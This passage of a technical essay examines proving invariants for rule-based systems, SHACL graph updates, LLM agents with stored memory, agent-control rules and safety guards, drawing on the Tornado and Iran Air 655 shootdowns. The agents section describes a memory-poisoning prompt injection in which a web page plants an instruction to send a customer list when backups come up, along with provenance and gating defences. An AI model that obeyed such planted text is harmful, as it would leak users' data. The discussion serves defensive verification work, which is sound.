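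The method works backwards through the update, as in calculating a weakest precondition. If an action adds to class B the nodes that fit a description φ, the method replaces B in the constraints with "B or φ". If the action removes those nodes from B, the method replaces B with "B and not φ". The result is a condition on the old graph that is true exactly when S is true of the new one.

Take an update that removes track x from Ship and then adds it to Plane, as R2a does. Write x for the property of being that track. The last action turns ¬(Ship ∧ Plane) into ¬(Ship ∧ (Plane ∨ x)), and the action before it turns this into

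¬((Ship ∧ ¬x) ∧ (Plane ∨ x)).

For track x, the first bracket is false, so the condition is true. For any other track, the condition is the same as the original ban, so the update preserves the ban. Without the removal, the condition would require that x is not a ship, which the ban doesn't guarantee. R2 has the same fault. In general, a program searches for a graph that satisfies S but not the rewritten condition. If none exists, the update is safe.

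The definition compares only the graphs before and after the whole update, so it allows momentary violations. In another of their examples, every patient must be either active or discharged, and anyone who treats a patient must be a registered physician or treat an active patient. An update with four actions discharges a patient:

1. Remove the patient from the active patients.
2. Add the patient to the discharged ones.
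3. Remove physicians who treat only this patient from the register.
4. Delete the links between this patient and the people treating them.

On Ahmetaj and colleagues' sample data, this update turns one valid graph into another. But after action 1 the patient is neither active nor discharged, and after action 3 an unregistered person is still treating someone. To exclude such states, an engineer would have to check the graph after every action, just as they would for the actions within a single rule firing.

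The researchers also mistakenly count the update as preserving the requirement for every graph. Suppose an unregistered person treats this patient and one other, who is already discharged. This meets the requirement before the update, because this patient is active. After the update, the person treats only the discharged patient, which breaks the requirement.

Deciding whether an update is safe can be very hard, depending on what the constraints and updates may contain.

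| Permitted features | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| All of SHACL | Undecidable |
| No chains or repetitions of links, no comparisons between links, no closed lists of permitted links | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| Also no counting beyond "at least one", and no links between whole sets of nodes at once | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The coNEXPTIME-complete ones are probably harder still, because even a counterexample may be exponentially large.

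IBM's formulas had 72 variables each, and a SAT solver needed less than a second for each one. A SHACL constraint, however, can connect any number of nodes, so the search has to consider graphs of every size. To prove undecidability, we can add to any specification the requirement that a new node c is not in a new class B. The update that adds c to B breaks this requirement in every graph that satisfied it, so the update counts as preserving the specification only if no graph satisfies the specification. No program can decide, for every SHACL specification, whether any graph satisfies it.

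Ahmetaj and colleagues also built a prototype that passes the question to a theorem prover. They tested it on random constraints of the most difficult kinds, because nobody had collected a comprehensive benchmark of real ones. In the first experiment, with 10 shapes, the running time grew linearly as the update went from 1 to 200 actions, and the prover reached no answer in 16% of cases. In the second, with 20 actions, the running time grew exponentially as the specification went from 10 to 70 shapes, and the prover reached no answer in 8% of cases. These are good results for a first prototype, especially as the amount of data in the graph doesn't affect the running time. But the prototype handles only unconditional changes to links, and rules such as R2a need conditional updates, which the theory includes.

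### Agents with a stored memory

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly uses a language model to choose the next step, carries out that step with a tool such as a browser or a payment service, and returns the result to the model. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. In Rushby and Crow's terms, the language model takes the place of select, the function that makes this choice. Nobody can write this function down for a language model, but weak verification doesn't require it. If the memory accepts changes only through a fixed set of operations, an engineer can prove that each operation preserves a condition, whatever the model outputs.

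The conditions can be familiar ones, such as that each track has one class, that each link refers to an existing record, and that no finished task returns to "open". Recent proofs have mostly been about where a record came from, which is a less familiar question.

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list. To a filter, the note looks like ordinary text written by the agent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) therefore labels each item with its origin when it enters the store, and anything derived from an untrusted item inherits the label. An untrusted item can't cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two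 independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action.

Louck checked this requirement with both of the methods used earlier for rule bases. A model checker searched a small version with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation in its 3,270 reachable states. When the gate judged items by their content instead, the search found a violation in the run "write untrusted item, paraphrase, act". Louck then added supporting conditions and started the model checker from every state that satisfied them, reachable or not. Every step preserved the conditions, so the strengthened requirement is inductive. Louck has extended the result to any number of items only by an argument on paper. One step in that argument is that paraphrasing changes only an item's text, which the gate never reads.

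In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. That model receives only a "handle" for the text, which it can pass on but not read. A person or a second language model has to confirm the exact value at a gate before the planning model can see it. Their main theorem is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed for that tool, character for character. They checked the proof in Lean for the single-user case, and it covers runs of any length and any behaviour by the model. A second theorem states that if two runs differ only in hidden content and the gate displays the same things in both, the planning model behaves the same way. This theorem limits what hidden text can do, but it isn't an invariant, because it compares two runs.

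These are strong results for such unpredictable programs, but both come from preprints and depend on items being labelled correctly when they enter the store. They also concern permission rather than truth. Jiang and colleagues state that "trusted" refers to an item's origin and authorisation, not to its accuracy. In their system, a user's confirmation can be reused, so an account number confirmed for one payment may turn up in a different payment later. Louck's method doesn't stop untrusted notes from biasing the agent's answers.

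False records can come from trusted sources too. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that learns to filter a table and then edit the first row, which fails when another table is ordered differently. No condition on a record's origin or format would exclude this one. MemGuard has a language model score each record and stores the scores with it, so that the system can reject weak records or keep them provisional. An engineer could prove that no record becomes active without a score, but the score is still an estimate.

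Free text causes a more basic problem. Suppose the record for track 7 has "ship" in its only class field and "now at 400 knots, treat as aircraft" in its notes field. The store satisfies the ban on double labels, yet the model reads both claims. To extend the ban to the notes, the engineer would need another trained model, with its own error rate, to decide whether a sentence describes track 7 as an aircraft.

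Text that the model has already read can also become outdated while the model is working. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, so the first agent books the old date even though the shared record is correct. Khan also reproduced a real fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one write silently overwrote another.

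Databases solved similar problems long ago by locking records or by checking before the commit that nothing has changed. Khan verified versions of both for agents, assuming that a model always gives the same output for the same input. In tests with real models, checking before the commit used about 8% more tokens on one workload, while locking used up to 2.3 times as many. The overhead seems acceptable, at least where an action can't be undone.

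### Rules that watch an agent's actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small rule language for controlling agents while they run. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's introductory example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider.

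The researchers wrote rules for three kinds of agent and tested them on existing collections of risky tasks.

| Agent | Test | Result with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 750 risky instructions | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run |
| Robot | Hazardous tasks in ten categories | No hazardous task succeeded, against up to 79% in a category without rules |
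| Self-driving car | Eight scenarios that led to traffic violations | No violations |

Wang and colleagues state that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe code executions. Of the 422 programs, 58 turned out not to contain the intended fault, and excluding them gives a rate of 333 out of 364, or 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let another 58 through as harmless. The robot also completed slightly fewer of its safe tasks, 54% instead of 59%. Evaluating the checks took one to three milliseconds, which is negligible for agents that run for ten seconds or more.

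Since the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, the tests mainly show that the language can express what is needed. They are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described. Rules written by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, did less well, catching 87% of the risky code, missing nearly three in ten unsafe robot tasks and preventing five of the eight traffic violations. One rule covered only the sensitive files mentioned in its examples.

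AgentSpec's rules mostly constrain actions, not internal state. A rule can also respond to a change of state, but "state" means what the agent has observed, such as a vehicle less than ten metres ahead. Such a rule runs after the change, so, like R3, it can correct a bad state but not prevent it. An engineer could still use AgentSpec to protect a memory store if every write is an action that a rule can intercept. For example, a rule could block adding "plane" to a track that already has "ship".

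### Analysing the rules themselves

Wang and colleagues tested their rules but proved nothing about the rule set as a whole. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, makes such proofs possible. Its policies determine who may do what to which resource. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, so Cedar can't have the problem that Rushby and Crow found in the MMU rules, where moving rules within the file changed the diagnosis.

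A compiler translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to handle things like numbers and text. The translation is exact, and the resulting formulas are decidable. The solver can prove that two sets of policies are equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same requests whatever the data.

This is enough to check the ban on double labels. Let P be the existing policies and F a policy that forbids adding a second label to a track. If P is equivalent to P with F added, P already denies every request that F would deny. If they are not equivalent, P allows some request that would add a second label.

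According to *Cedar* (2024), its designers balanced the language to allow this exact translation. They also modelled it in Lean and proved important properties of the design. The task is easier than verifying a rule base in one important respect, because a policy only permits or forbids a request and doesn't change any facts. The ban becomes an invariant of the store only if every write needs Cedar's permission and Cedar checks each write against current data.

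Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a faulty "forbid" policy does not block the requests it was written to block. Cedar includes a validator that helps developers avoid such mistakes.

### What can one read from a trained network?

A network's internal state consists of activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. "Track 7 is a ship" may correspond to a pattern across thousands of activations. No designer chose this pattern or wrote it down, so the formula "ship(t) ∈ W" has nothing to refer to.

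Researchers try to find such patterns with probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train on recorded activations. To build one for "ship", they run the network on many inputs with and without ships, and then find weights w and a threshold b such that

w · a > b

is usually true of the activations a when there is a ship and false otherwise. With a second probe for "plane", one can write down a ban on double labels, namely that the two probes never both exceed their thresholds. This is easy to check for any one input.

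An invariant has to cover every input, though. Suppose that 10,000 independent test inputs produce no double label. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. This gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in 10,000, but only for inputs of the same kind as the test inputs. Such statistical evidence supports a reliability requirement, but it is a poor guide to how the system handles inputs designed by an attacker.

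Even a mathematical proof that covered every input would not establish what the probe detects. The probe for "ship" may instead respond to words about the sea, which usually occur together with ships. Or the network may contain the pattern but not use it to compute its output.

Researchers at Anthropic have made progress on determining whether the network uses what they find inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the tool identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the average causal effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate the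 finding in a band of intermediate layers. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

This is closer to a list of facts than a probe's output is, because it links internal patterns to what the model is likely to say. One could try to require that "ship" and "plane" are never both active for track 7. But an average effect over many contexts doesn't determine the effect in a particular one. We also can't tell from a list of active concepts alone which track each concept belongs to. And since most of the model's processing happens outside this set of concepts, a second label might influence the output without appearing in the set.

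### Guards around the network

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers shouldn't rely on the network itself. They use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that failures will be rarer than some stated limit. Testing alone can't support such a claim for critical systems. If a system has run for n hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure. A test would have to last about 115,000 years to support the airline industry's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

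Engineers close this gap by studying the design. If they are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. Reaching that confidence requires a detailed understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They acknowledge that researchers have linked some concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but think this is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

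They don't regard explicit rules as a solution either. They think expert systems died out partly because individually reasonable rules could be inconsistent or incomplete when combined. Modern symbolic AI has better tools, but its conclusions still depend on premises that may not have been validated.

They recommend surrounding the untrusted parts with simpler ones. For a self-driving car, their most elaborate architecture works roughly as follows:

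1. Perception systems of different designs build one shared local model, which describes the surrounding road and objects.
2. An AI planner uses this model to choose actions.
3. A conventionally programmed guard checks those actions against the local model.
4. A backup guard that uses no machine learning can override everything else, for example by braking.
5. A detector recognises the driving situation and selects a suitable backup guard, since heavy traffic and an open motorway need different ones.

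The assurance depends on the backup guards and the detector. The other layers are meant to keep emergency interventions rare, because a car that keeps braking hard is unacceptable.

The local model is an explicit description, so engineers can write invariants for it, but the model may still be inaccurate. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. During the last 5.6 seconds, its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternately as one and the other, then as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. The record never shows her with two classes at once, so a ban on double labels would not have detected the problem. The changes of class kept the car from ever predicting her path, and a transition property that limits such changes would have detected them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate safety system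 could keep a conservative distance from every object, regardless of its class.

The best argument for working on the networks is that guards often need them too. Except in simple cases, such as keeping an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed area, a guard has to perceive its surroundings to assess an action. Automatic emergency braking helps prevent rear-end collisions, but in tests it did not help with side collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept for this reason that both approaches are needed, although they call existing proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

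One can also argue that verifying a single property doesn't require understanding the whole network. For example, researchers have verified some aspects of how networks detect traffic lanes. But lane detection is also possible without machine learning, and methods that guarantee stable outputs under small changes to the input haven't scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

The evidence currently favours using guards to enforce invariants. The proofs by Louck and by Jiang and colleagues work because they assume nothing about what the language model does and rely only on restrictions on what the surrounding program accepts. The Jacobian lens may help engineers decide what to monitor inside a model, but before it could support an invariant, someone would have to establish what its readings mean and then prove that the condition holds for every possible input.

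## Is a system that keeps its invariants safe?

Suppose that engineers have proved the ban on double labels for R1, R2a and R2b, the corrected track rules, and that a guard also checks every change to working memory. They now know that no track ever has both labels. To conclude that the system will not contribute to an accident, they would also have to know that:

- the program in use behaves as the proof assumes;
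- the facts in working memory fit the world;
- people and other programs act on those facts and not on something else;
- no dangerous state satisfies the invariant.

As the mistyped version of R1 showed, a system can satisfy the ban and still be wrong. The corrected rules label every fast track a plane, including a speedboat that passes the speed threshold. If the radar loses track 7 after a slow reading, the label "ship" stays in working memory no matter how fast the object is moving now. If the program restarts and loses all its tracks, the ban still holds, because an empty working memory satisfies every "never both" condition.

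A proof that the rules keep an invariant may not apply to the program that runs them. An engine might use two processors to match and fire rules in parallel. One finds that R1 applies to track 7, which is slow and unlabelled. Before R1 fires, the sensor reports that the track is fast, and the other processor finds that R2b applies. Both rules then fire, and track 7 has two labels although each rule passed its check. The proof assumed that a rule fires in the state in which the engine matched it. For this kind of reason, Johnson's *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* calls for developers of life-critical systems to verify the reasoning algorithm and its implementation as well as the rules, and to verify that the algorithm meets its deadlines.

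Developers can also change the rules after the proof. For example, a developer might delete the condition "not ship(t)" from R2b because it looks superfluous when R2a already deals with ships. That would turn R2b back into R2, the rule behind the original fault, and the proof on file would still describe the rules as they were before the deletion.

Finally, the invariant may be the wrong one. A warship's crew may need to tell an airliner from a fighter, and an invariant that treats both simply as planes doesn't ensure that the system can do so. Proof tools can't detect this kind of mistake. Johnson points out that a static checker finds only errors that violate the "metaknowledge" its users supply, which is their statements of what the system should and should not do.

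### A Tornado with only one label

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The battery's computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics. When the Tornado began to descend, its profile matched that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery also sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

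In the rule format used here, the classification might read:

missile-profile(t), not friend(t) ⇒ assert missile(t).

The negated condition is true whenever working memory has no record of a friendly reply, whatever the reason. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query only in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

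Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that the track ever had two classes at once, or that the computer failed to follow its criteria. A ban on contradictory labels would therefore have held throughout, so enforcing it would have changed nothing.

The Board objected that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and said they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. A condition to match would count a track as an anti-radiation missile only if it fit that threat. This could have stopped the system from classifying the Tornado as one, although the summary does not establish that it would have.

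An invariant could also forbid firing until the battery has queried the track in both modes. Because the battery had no Mode 1 codes, this rule would have prevented the launch, along with any launch against a real missile. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado, since there is no firm evidence that its IFF answered any query during the mission. The Board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

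Waiting would probably have prevented the accident, because the computer would have reclassified the track once its flight path changed. But requiring a classification to last for some time before the crew may fire uses up part of the minute they have against a real missile. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Of the eight contributory factors the Board listed, only the classification criteria were part of the computer's program.

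### Iran Air 655 and track number 4474

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The system's data were correct on two points that the crew got wrong. The airliner climbed throughout its flight, but crew members reported it was descending. The airliner also sent only a Mode III reply, which civil aircraft use, but the crew believed it had sent a Mode II code they associated with Iranian F-14s.

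The Mode II report came from the officer's console for identifying aircraft. The console accepted replies from an area that did not move with the selected aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civil and military traffic, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still accepting replies from the airfield after the airliner had left. Investigators concluded that the operator had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner, and that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large display.

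The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The ship first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the airliner's number later changed to 4131. Someone at one console had selected track 4474 while it was still the airliner. About two minutes before the launch, someone at the same console selected that number again for five seconds, but by then it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away.

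According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the US Navy, the captain asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but it described a US Navy jet approaching its carrier. The 1988 investigators did not connect the answer to this jet. They found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and suggested that a crew member under stress had misread his display or confused range with altitude.

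One detail in the 1988 record favours Cox's account. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the ship's system had shown the airliner at about 380 knots. But the published timeline gives only one altitude for the distant aircraft, so it doesn't confirm that the aircraft was descending.

The table restates these events as conditions on the system's records and settings. Nobody had required the system to meet these conditions, and the investigators judged that it had worked as designed.

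| Condition | Did it hold? | Would enforcing it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The console accepts replies only from the selected track's current position | No | It would probably have prevented the false Mode II report, but perhaps not the launch |
| A track has the tag "F-14" only if the system holds a Mode II reply from it | No | Probably not, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
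| No two aircraft have the same track number at once | Yes, for 4131 | No |
| No track number passes to another aircraft within an hour | No, for 4474 | Possibly, if the captain did ask about 4474 |

The chairman, Admiral William Crowe, argued that without the F-14 identification the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. The reviewers disagreed about the importance of the reported descent. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

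Even if track number 4474 referred to exactly one aircraft at every moment, it could still have misled anyone who remembered which aircraft it referred to earlier. To enforce a rule against reusing numbers too soon, the system would have to keep a list of recently retired numbers.

The investigators also thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. An invariant on working memory can't prevent people from telling each other something that differs from that data.

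### From a hazard to a condition

Engineers can avoid choosing an irrelevant invariant by starting from the harm. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) examined how automation might take over tasks from one of an aircraft's two pilots. They recommend Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the hazard analysis. In outline, engineers list possible accidents and hazards, diagram who or what controls each process, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and look for the causes of those actions.

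For a simple air-defence rule base, which is an illustration and not the Patriot's program, the steps might go as follows:

1. The hazard is that the crew fires at a friendly aircraft.
2. The unsafe control action is to assert engage(t), which marks track t as a target, when t is friendly.
3. Possible causes are that the system never queried the track in a mode that friendly aircraft use, that the query is too old, that the aircraft can't answer, or that the system attached its answer to another track.
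4. The first two causes are visible in working memory, so the engineers turn them into a condition. They record the absence of the other two as assumptions.

Let asked(t, m, s) mean that the system queried track t in mode m at time s, in seconds, and let friend(t) record a friendly reply. The condition is then a transition property:

engage(t) ∉ W and engage(t) ∈ W′ ⇒ friend(t) ∉ W and, for every mode m on the list of required modes, there is some asked(t, m, s) ∈ W with 1 ≤ now − s ≤ 10.

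The system thus needs a query sent within the last ten seconds, but long enough ago for a reply to have arrived. As an invariant on engage(t), this condition would fail once the latest query is more than ten seconds old, even if no rule has fired. A reply may also arrive after the system has marked the target. A separate invariant should therefore forbid friend(t) and engage(t) from holding at the same time, and the sensor step that adds friend(t) must withdraw the mark.

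The list of modes should come from the orders for the operation, and a missing code should raise an alarm. If the program instead derives the list from the codes someone has loaded, a battery without Mode 1 codes satisfies the condition by querying in Mode 4 alone. If the list is empty, the system satisfies the condition without any queries.

The remaining assumptions need checks outside the rule base:

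| Assumption | How it failed | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft can answer | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about | Query every aircraft after take-off, as the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended |
| A reply comes from the track it is attached to | The operator on the Vincennes attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner | Make the console's listening area follow the selected track, an option the investigators asked the US Navy to study |
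| The crew act on what the system has recorded | The crew reported a descent while the data showed a climb | Show altitude on the large displays, which could not show it in real time in 1988 |

Johnson proposes rating each condition by whether its failure could cause loss of life or property, or only inefficiency or discomfort, and reserving the most rigorous methods, such as formal proof, for the most critical conditions.

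### Are invariants still worth proving?

A proof of consistency doesn't show that a system is safe, because both accidents might have happened with every label consistent. The proof does rule out a definite class of failures, including some that tests can easily miss, such as the dependence on rule order in NASA's MMU prototype. To write the proof, engineers must also list every way facts can enter working memory, and each item on that list is an assumption about a sensor, a person or another program.

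Rushby noted in 1988 that software engineers were still debating whether the techniques that best make a program work well are also the best for showing that it can't go badly wrong. The answer matters less if a project uses both kinds of technique. An invariant can define the minimum competency, and tests against real tracks can reveal errors such as the speedboat labeled "plane".

Alves and colleagues suggest two tests for the conditions in a monitor that compares a flight with a model of safe flight. Good flights should rarely or never violate the model, and every departure from safe operation should violate at least one part of it. Engineers can apply the same tests to a set of invariants by replaying records of normal operation and of accidents. A set that contained only the ban on double labels would fail the second test on the Tornado's track, because the accident did not violate that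 ban.

A system can also satisfy its invariants by ceasing to operate. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and disconnected, which was correct if its only requirement was never to fly on unreliable data. One of the pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the ocean, killing everyone on board. Alves and colleagues consider continued operation under such conditions perhaps the hardest thing to assure. They suggest that a future system could estimate the missing data from satellite positioning and recent readings, although this can't support strong guarantees.

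For the track system, the equivalent requirement is that every track with a current reading gets a label within, say, two seconds. An empty working memory then fails the check if a source independent of the rule base shows that there are tracks to report. A fixed radar reflector at a known position could serve as a test track. Alves and colleagues give a similar example, in which a monitor uses a map to predict that a car's camera system should report a petrol station on the left. This kind of check also works for trained networks, where engineers can rarely state conditions on internal facts. It shows only that the system is running and interpreting its surroundings with some accuracy.

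Simple monitors have a further advantage. Let a be the probability that the main system fails on a given occasion, and b the probability that its monitor contains a fault. A fault-free monitor never misses a violation of its property, so a violation can go unnoticed only if the monitor has a fault and the main system fails. The probability of this is at most

a × b.

With a = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100, the product is one in 100,000. Multiplying works here because whether the monitor contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. One can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems in this way, because both may fail on the same difficult input. Both numbers are estimates, and one mistaken belief can make both too low. The result also covers only the property that the monitor checks. A monitor for double labels would not have raised an alarm about the Tornado. A monitor may also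 raise false alarms, which the formula doesn't count.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, usually safety. It breaks a top claim into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. In the air-defence example, the top claim might be that the system never marks a friendly aircraft as a target.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
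|---|---|
| Every step satisfies the condition on engage(t) | A proof for each rule and each kind of input |
| The engine behaves as the proof assumes | Verification and testing of the engine |
| The rules in use are the ones that engineers proved | Version records |
| Friendly aircraft answer within a second in at least one required mode, and the system records friend(t) for the right track and keeps it | IFF checks after take-off, trials, monitors |

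Alves and colleagues require the subclaims to imply the claim above them, not just make it plausible. These subclaims do imply it, provided the list of required modes is not empty. Suppose the system marks a friendly aircraft. The first three subclaims imply that it queried the aircraft in every required mode at least a second earlier and has no record of a friendly reply. The fourth implies that it must have such a record, which is a contradiction. The argument would fail without the third subclaim, because the proof might then be about an outdated version of the rules.

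A rule base that never marks anything would satisfy this top claim, so the case needs another top claim, that the system marks real missiles in time. The evidence for that claim would come mainly from timed tests.

Evidence is never certain. Alves and colleagues treat a subclaim as a premise once the evidence for it crosses some threshold. If engineers are 99% confident in each of the four subclaims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4%, however the subclaims are related. Dependence matters far more when a case relies on one safeguard to work if another fails. The Patriot battery lacked part of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace, and the Board believed that its absence might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. If each safeguard had failed independently once in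 100 times, both would have failed together once in 10,000 times, but a common cause can make joint failure much more likely.

The argument should also be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it have looked for everything that could undermine it and can't imagine new information that would change their minds. The Tornado's silent IFF fault is such information, since it defeats the fourth subclaim. Reviewers of a written case can challenge a specific sentence, such as "friendly aircraft answer", but someone still has to realize that a power supply fault could make it false.

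This proposed approach has little direct evidence behind it. Alves and colleagues concede that current certification has produced safe aircraft, but that no one really understands which of its practices are responsible. Methods based on assurance cases therefore can't yet guarantee the same result, and a project that adopts them would be unwise to drop the older practices.
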